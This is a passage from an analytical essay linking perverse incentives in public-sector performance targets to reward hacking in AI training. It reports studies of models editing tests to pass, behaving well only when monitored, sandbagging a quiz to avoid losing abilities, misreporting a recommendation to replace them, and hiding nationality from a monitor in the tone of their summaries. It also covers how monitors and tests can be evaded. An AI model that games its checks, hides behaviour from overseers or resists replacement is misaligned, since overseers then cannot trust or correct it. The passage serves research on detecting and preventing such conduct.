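Two further models had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. After they learned to cheat, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned how the models cheated, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned a general tendency to follow its grader's preferences, whereas Kimi K2.5 may have learned little more than how to edit the tests.

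The study is good evidence that awareness of the measurer guided the late version of o3, because neither a fixed habit nor loyalty to the developer explains the result. But the evidence that this awareness grew comes from a single training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both copies of the early version broke the promise far less often than that version had before this training, perhaps because training on so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. The method also doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something later.

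### Reasoning about graders, and the dispute over it

Researchers have also tracked the growth of awareness by reading what models write as they work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its task. They examined part of o3's capability training, which taught it to solve problems, before it had any safety training.

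During this period, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model never made this remark on tests of ability, but its broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a task where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, the length of its reasoning stayed about the same while the share of samples that mentioned oversight rose steadily.

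Successful reward hacking remained very rare in o3's training tasks over the same period, so the model was probably not just learning to describe cheating that had been rewarded. But more reasoning about oversight did not always change what the model did. In one test, it could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers. It reasoned about oversight more and more, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

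Critics think researchers read too much into such transcripts. They object in part that the definition depends on the task writer's private intentions. A model receives only text, and nothing in it marks where the story of the task ends. A sensible reader given an exam question will consider how the examiner is likely to mark the answer. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's examples, the model had to decide whether a piece of text was part of developers' oversight of its behaviour. It could hardly answer without considering who had written the text and why.

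The critics also appeal to everyday experience. Models that cheat in tests do much ordinary work without looking for an answer key, and many of their bad habits seem too inflexible to be strategic. A chatbot may keep using a stock phrase after a user has explained that it is annoying and the chatbot has agreed. If it were using the phrase to please the user, it should have stopped at that point. Such habits look more like reflexes that scored well in training.

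Defenders of the research reply that many of the examples are much clearer than the one about developers' oversight. In one, a model given an impossible programming task considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for the requirements, although the task had not mentioned hidden tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also do not treat such reasoning as harmful in itself, and they found no sign that the model had become malicious in general.

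The frequency of these remarks is a poor measure of strategy, as the critics say, because some of them are just careful reading. But the experiment with opposite beliefs does not depend on how anyone interprets the remarks, and it found an increase over the same training run. The appeal to everyday experience is compatible with that result. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task, so the same model may rely on habit in conversation and reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. Such reasoning is uncommon in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of the turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

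A fall in such remarks is as hard to interpret as a rise. In the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training, reasoning about oversight in the log task had fallen from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples, and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about oversight while still taking it into account.

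### Knowing about a test and knowing what it rewards

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, now occurs in models from several developers. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It can affect behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some internal features of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved more.

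Models that notice a test may still behave badly in it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, such as how an agent responds to a warning or restriction partway through a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

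Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying that an evaluation was under way made no significant difference. Telling a model the test's correct objective moved its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective moved them in the other. This fits the definition of awareness of the measurer, which requires a model to represent how it is scored as well as who scores it. For example, a hospital that expects an inspection has little to act on unless it knows what the inspectors will count.

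The results of a small experiment from the same month seem at first to conflict with this. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, a task that contains a tempting shortcut to see whether models take it. In some runs, the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. With this statement, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while for the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

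The wording may explain the disagreement. A sentence that mentions a benchmark of *behaviour* reveals part of the objective, and Fable 5.2 may have worked out the rest. Fable 5.1's small change is what we would expect from a habit, although the model may have failed to connect the sentence with the shortcut. The agents in *BAITBENCH* similarly kept most of their shortcuts after a warning. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the comparison used only one honeypot.

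Fable 5.2's low rate of cheating in honeypots was also a poor guide to its honesty. When peralice gave it an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, the model exploited them. In some honeypot runs that at first looked honest, it had also described its solution with numbers slightly different from those in its code.

### A reward that strengthened what it did not reward

To have a stake in later decisions, a model must care about what happens after the score as well as be aware of the measurer. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a model the goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a desire to keep operating as a means to that end, and knowledge of how oversight works. They did not show it examples of behaving differently when unobserved. They then studied how an ordinary reward affected it.

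The researchers then rewarded it for doing its tasks well and for obeying a company policy that made it less helpful to users. As a sales assistant, for example, it had to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. If *m* is the share of monitored episodes in which the model obeys the policy, and *u* is the share of unmonitored ones, the difference that oversight makes is

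*m* − *u*

Training scored only monitored episodes, so *u* had no effect on the reward. A model that always obeyed (*m* = 1, *u* = 1) would score exactly as well as one that obeyed only when watched (*m* = 1, *u* = 0).

After this training, the average gap in the three kinds of task ranged from 43 to 95 percentage points, compared with 1 to 18 before. The sales assistant had the largest gap, nearly always recommending the expensive plan when monitored and almost never when unmonitored. The models described a motive in their written reasoning. Even before the reward training, one wrote that breaking the policy could get it taken out of service, which would prevent it from helping future customers.

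Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave the same reward training to a control model without the special goals. The control showed no gap in two of the three kinds of task. It did show one in the sales task, which the researchers attribute to following the policy rather than to reasoning about oversight. Its gap in that task was 35 points even before the reward training, compared with 10 for the model with the special goals. A gap is therefore not enough to identify a schemer, so the researchers also had to classify the models' reasons.

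These results suggest that optimisation without prior agency did not produce the strategy, but greatly strengthened a weak strategy that was already there. This can happen even though the reward does not favour the strategy, because training strengthens whatever led the model to obey in the scored episodes. If the model obeyed because that was the policy, the tendency carries over to unmonitored work, but if it obeyed because someone was watching, training strengthens a reason that does not apply there.

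The conclusion holds only for fairly similar tasks. The gap carried over between the three kinds of task but not to a test of self-preservation, in which an agent had to summarise a recommendation that it be replaced. The model misreported the recommendation in 13 per cent of cases before the reward training and in about 5 to 11 per cent afterwards. The whole result appeared in one other model, part of it in a second, and none of it in the Nemotron models. The researchers also chose versions of the tasks in which the strategic motive was common, and the control received much less training of any kind before the reward stage. With longer training, the gap began to shrink in some runs, so it may not be permanent.

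### Evidence of holding back

In that experiment, the model raised its score by obeying a policy it disliked, so it never had to give up any reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report a closer test of holding back. Without giving o3 a goal of its own, they told it that a high score on a quiz would lead the developer to remove some of its abilities and not release it. A version from near the end of capability training underperformed in 1.7 per cent of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8 per cent.

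The released model seems to have been at least partly concerned about its release or the loss of its abilities, a goal that would reach past the episode. It may sometimes have guessed instead that the test rewarded a low score, which would require only awareness, not such a goal. A variation on the quiz shows that the incentive mattered. During capability training, o3 reasoned more and more about being evaluated when a high score would block its release, but not when a low score would.

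OpenAI gives further examples in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes asked for its work to be left out of training or given a negative reward. Asking for a worse score because of its later effect closely resembles what the GPs with the prescribing target do, although the model may have wanted to prevent bad behaviour rather than get easier terms.

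No model in these cases clearly gave up reward while caring only about reward within the episode. The results so far are therefore consistent with the prediction, but the tests have been weak because researchers rarely know a model's goals. Giving a model a goal, as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues did, avoids this difficulty but does not show how often such goals arise in ordinary training.

### How training can build awareness of the measurer

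The predictions treat optimisation alone and awareness of the measurer as separate conditions, but in AI training the first can lead to the second. The early and late versions of o3 came from the same run, in which an ordinary process that raised scores also made the model much more responsive to its grader.

A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own marking scheme. A trick that adds 10 points on only one kind of task raises the average score by 0.1. A general practice of working out what the grader checks might add only 2 points on each task, but it would raise the average by 2. If gradual changes to the model can produce both, training will reinforce the general practice much more strongly, even if the training program contains no representation of a grader.

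Evidence from a model's internal representations supports this account. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented easy-to-cheat tasks differently from other tasks, and that its unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model to score, so training would tend to preserve it.

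A model can thus start taking a shortcut out of blind habit and later take it with its grader in mind, with no change in the score. The levels still describe what a failure needs at a given moment, but a developer cannot assign a model to a level once and assume it will stay there.

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of optimisation alone appear in any model that learns from an incomplete score | Simple agents and best-of-*n* selection fail without representing a grader | Supported where the score competes with unmeasured work or contains very large errors |
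| These failures grow with training pressure | Quality falls as optimisation gets stronger; gaming rose after reasoning training in all four pairs of models | Mostly supported, though some proxies stay harmless |
| They do not depend on whether the model thinks it is watched | In peralice's honeypot, Fable 5.1 hardly changed and Fable 5.2 changed a great deal | Plausible for habits, but little tested |
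| Failures that need awareness change with beliefs about the grader | The late o3 broke its promise in 87 or 9 per cent of cases, depending on its beliefs; stating a test's objective changed results for Hsu and Arnesen | Well supported, mainly on short tasks |
| Holding back needs a goal that reaches past the episode | The released o3 sometimes underperformed to avoid later consequences; an internal OpenAI model asked for negative reward | Consistent so far, but weakly tested |
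| A model trained by optimisation alone stays unaware of the measurer | Sensitivity to the grader rose during o3's training | False |

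## Why remedies for one kind of failure can worsen the other

If this classification of failures is right, the two kinds should need different remedies. Changing what a score covers should affect any process that responds to the score, whether or not a strategic actor is involved. Changing what the measured party expects the controller to do should affect only a party that looks ahead. A remedy for one kind of failure may therefore do nothing for the other, or make it worse.

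### Smith's grid of remedies

Smith's 1995 paper includes a grid of ten remedies against the eight failures he identified, with a plus sign where a remedy should help and a minus sign where it might do harm. In 2001, Goddard and Smith extended the grid to cover complacency and added an eleventh remedy, year-on-year targets. The table counts the signs in the 2001 version.

| Remedy | Failures it helps | Failures it worsens | Main use |
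|---|---|---|---|
| Involve staff at all levels | 9 | 0 | All nine failures |
| Use indicators flexibly, and not only for control | 9 | 0 | All nine failures |
| Keep the system under review | 7 | 0 | Ossification |
| Try to quantify every objective | 6 | 1 | Tunnel vision |
| Seek expert interpretation | 5 | 0 | Misinterpretation |
| Audit the data | 3 | 0 | Misrepresentation |
| Measure patients' satisfaction | 3 | 3 | Services whose results are hard to measure |
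| Nurture long careers | 2 | 1 | Myopia |
| Set year-on-year targets | 1 | 1 (gaming) | Complacency |
| Set benchmarks independent of past activity | 1 | 0 | Gaming |
| Keep only a few indicators | 1 | 4 | Misinterpretation |

These entries are judgements, most of them untested. Two remedies, flexible use and involving staff, are rated as helping with every failure. Flexible use weakens the link between a score and its consequences, and both blind selection and strategy depend on that link, so it is weak evidence that remedies in general carry over from one kind of failure to the other. Involving staff should produce better indicators, because people who do the work can foresee how a target will go wrong. It may also teach them how to exploit the indicator, so its plus sign for gaming is less convincing.

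### Long careers and short horizons

Managers who expect to stay in post for a long time have a reason to care about results that arrive late, which counters myopia. But they also have more years to benefit from an easy target. Smith noticed that these managers have the most to gain from gaming, which conflicts with his own advice on myopia.

The size of the conflict depends on *γ*, the factor that multiplies a gain's value for each year it is delayed. An example is the earlier task, with a loss of 1 now and a gain of 2 in four years, combined with a target that moves halfway towards each year's result.

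| *γ* | Net value of the long-term task | Value of £1 earned on an extra operation, after later targets rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.88 | 67p |
| 0.7 | −0.52 | 46p |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 18p |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 10p |

A manager patient enough to take on the task (*γ* above about 0.84) gains at most 27 pence from the extra operation. If targets did not depend on the clinic's own results, the operation would be worth the full £1 to any manager, however patient. Long careers are therefore safer when the controller bases its benchmarks on something other than the clinic's own results.

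Controllers can also counter myopia without lengthening managers' time horizons, by scoring present activities that lead to good results later. Smith suggested, for instance, judging managers on vaccination rates instead of later levels of disease. A manager who leaves next year then still gains from vaccinating children today. However, the controller must know which activities lead to good results, and staff may fixate on the activities themselves.

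Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a similar combination for AI training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn a reward that none of them would earn alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

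*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The forecast must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It was rewarded for writing correct tests and then for writing a program that passed them. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 1, but the program then earns 1 if the tests are easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training favours easy tests because the total reward is 2 rather than 1.6. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 1 either way, so it does not favour easy tests. In the actual experiment, ordinary training led to simple tests and poor programs with high scores. MONA led to lower scores but better programs, as measured by separate, more thorough tests.

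In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide each one from the rewritten version. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

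The monitor may not have caused the concealment. The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used the code. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality.

In the third setting, a simulated agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the original published data to confirm a hacking rate of 91.5 per cent under ordinary training and zero under MONA, where the agent did as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with ones from a trained model. The best run also had no hacking, but the agent did as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That may be due more to the run's very short training than to the forecasts.

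MONA gives up some performance in return for this safety. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for models then in use.

Letting the overseer learn from outcomes would recover some of that performance, but it brings the hacking back. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality in its decisions.

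MONA also does not prevent one-step shortcuts, such as writing a program that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. It removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model that already has long-term goals could still hold back or plan ahead, just as a manager on a shorter contract could if they cared about the hospital's targets after leaving.

### More indicators

A longer list of indicators leaves less work unmeasured, which counters tunnel vision. It may also reduce gaming, since Goddard and colleagues thought a single indicator was easier to game than a range. But each added indicator can introduce its own errors, and staff may waste time trying to work out which one really counts, as one finance director predicted. Bevan and Hood conclude from Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will avoid serious distortion.

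AI developers can add indicators through a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader model checks one by one. A criterion for a question about pregnancy might require the answer to mention a particular change in the blood. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model can score higher on the criteria while its answers become less precise, relevant and concise.

In one such case, reported in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. A grader that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. The rubric had many criteria, but about 90 per cent of its weight was on things an answer should contain, so the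 model could score better by writing more and making more claims.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions. Training improved the answers on coverage criteria but made them worse on physicians' criteria that the training score left out. The same judge applied both sets, so a difference between judges cannot explain the gap. One answer about a baby's fever ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

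A developer could respond by adding penalties for length or error, but a model may learn to avoid only what triggers the penalty. Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run in which a model did this when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to its written reasoning.

### Last year's result or everyone's target

Goddard and Smith thought the yellow ratings in the NHS's traffic-light system could encourage complacency. Their remedy was to ask each organisation to improve on its own past results, which creates the ratchet effect. If next year's target equals this year's result, an extra operation earns £1 now but loses £1 next year by raising the target. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, the operation is worth only 10 pence.

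A controller can instead give everyone the same target, which removes the reason to hold back. But Bevan and Hood point out that system-wide targets increase crowding at the threshold, while targets based on past performance reduce crowding but strengthen the ratchet. A uniform target therefore removes a failure that needs foresight, or a selection process that can replace it, and encourages one that needs only optimisation.

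Comparing similar organisations avoids some of this. Suppose a clinic's target is last year's average for ten clinics, including itself. An extra operation raises next year's target by only a tenth of an operation, so it is worth 91 pence instead of 10. But Goddard and Smith warn that most organisations differ in so many ways that "similar" is hard to define. If one of the ten clinics treats much sicker patients, the comparison will make it look inefficient. The remedy for gaming (at the bottom of the table of capacities) then causes misinterpretation (at the top), which needs no optimiser.

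### Audit and uncertainty

An audit can deter anyone who knows about it. If false figures would gain a trust £10,000 undetected but cost it £100,000 if an auditor found them, cheating pays only when the chance of discovery is below about 9 per cent. Goddard and colleagues interviewed a medical director who had refused to admit more emergency patients just to raise the hospital's activity figures. He thought doing so would be poor clinical practice and was sure someone would notice.

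Deterrence requires only that people expect an audit. A process without foresight changes only after auditors have begun to correct false reports or penalise those who send them. Penalties can also fall on the wrong people, because, as Goddard and colleagues point out, doctors may record the truth and managers further up may alter it.

Audit does little about tunnel vision, because a clinic that spends all ten hours on measured work can report its results truthfully. It may even worsen the neglect of unmeasured work. Suppose the clinic in the ten-hour example must report an indicator of 3.00. A dishonest manager could spend seven hours on measured work, achieve 2.65 and report 3.00. If an audit prevents this, the manager has to spend nine hours on measured work. The true value of the day's work then falls from 4.38 to 4.00, so patients get worse care even though the reported figure is accurate.

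A more reliable grader has a similar limitation in AI training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge from the same family as the training grader with a different judge. Before training, the same-family judge passed answers that the other judge failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half. Better checking should reduce that leniency. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that even with stronger checking, judges without the rubric tended to prefer the original model. The stronger grader applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric still left out important qualities.

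Smith also suggested that a controller might leave some uncertainty about which indicator it will use. If it picks one of ten at random, a manager who has manipulated one of them benefits only a tenth of the time. This protection lasts only while the manager cannot find out which indicator was picked, and it gives staff another reason to try. A clinic that tosses coins cannot try to find out, but its work will still not count if none of the ten indicators covers it. Uncertainty can therefore reduce tunnel vision only if the controller might measure the neglected work.

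*Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI by randomly choosing which of a rubric's criteria to score at each training step. This may keep a model from tuning its answers to a fixed checklist, and it does not require the model to know about the uncertainty. But dropping criteria cannot supply a missing one, such as a reward for brevity. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training begins, which addresses the cause of tunnel vision more directly.

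### Tests for a model that may plan around them

How well more testing works as a remedy for bad behaviour depends on what produces the behaviour. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that runs a coding model on 1,000 tests, withdraws it if it writes insecure code in any of them, and otherwise uses it 10,000 times. The table compares a model that has a careless habit with models that want to write insecure code once in use and gain nothing from writing secure code. The last row applies the researchers' reasoning to an invented rate of 1 per cent.

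| Kind of model | Chance of passing every test | Insecure programs in use, on average, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time, from habit | 0.004% | 100 |
| Strategic, and recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 |
| Strategic, but cannot tell tests from use | 37% | 10 |
| Strategic, and sees an unmistakable sign of real use 1 per cent of the time | 100% | 100 |

In the third row, the model chooses a probability *p* of writing insecure code to maximise

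(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p* × 10,000

which is the chance of passing multiplied by the number of insecure programs it can expect to write afterwards. The best *p* is about one in a thousand. With ten times as many tests, the model would write only about one insecure program in use.

Extra tests make no difference in the second and fourth rows. The model in the fourth row behaves well until it sees a clear sign of real use, and no test contains one. The company would do better to make its tests more realistic, or to remove the signs that distinguish real use. Neither step would reveal harm that the testers cannot recognise. If a strategic model can write flaws that they would miss or mistake for honest errors, it will do so both in tests and in real use. A realistic test that checks only for security would also fail to reveal that a model's programs are hard to maintain.

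Kovařík and colleagues include cases where nothing reasons about the test, such as Ofria's digital organisms, which selection made behave as if they had planned to deceive the tester. They therefore advise developers to design tests that can withstand strategic behaviour unless there is compelling evidence both that the model cannot plan in this way and that no selection pressure could produce the same effect.
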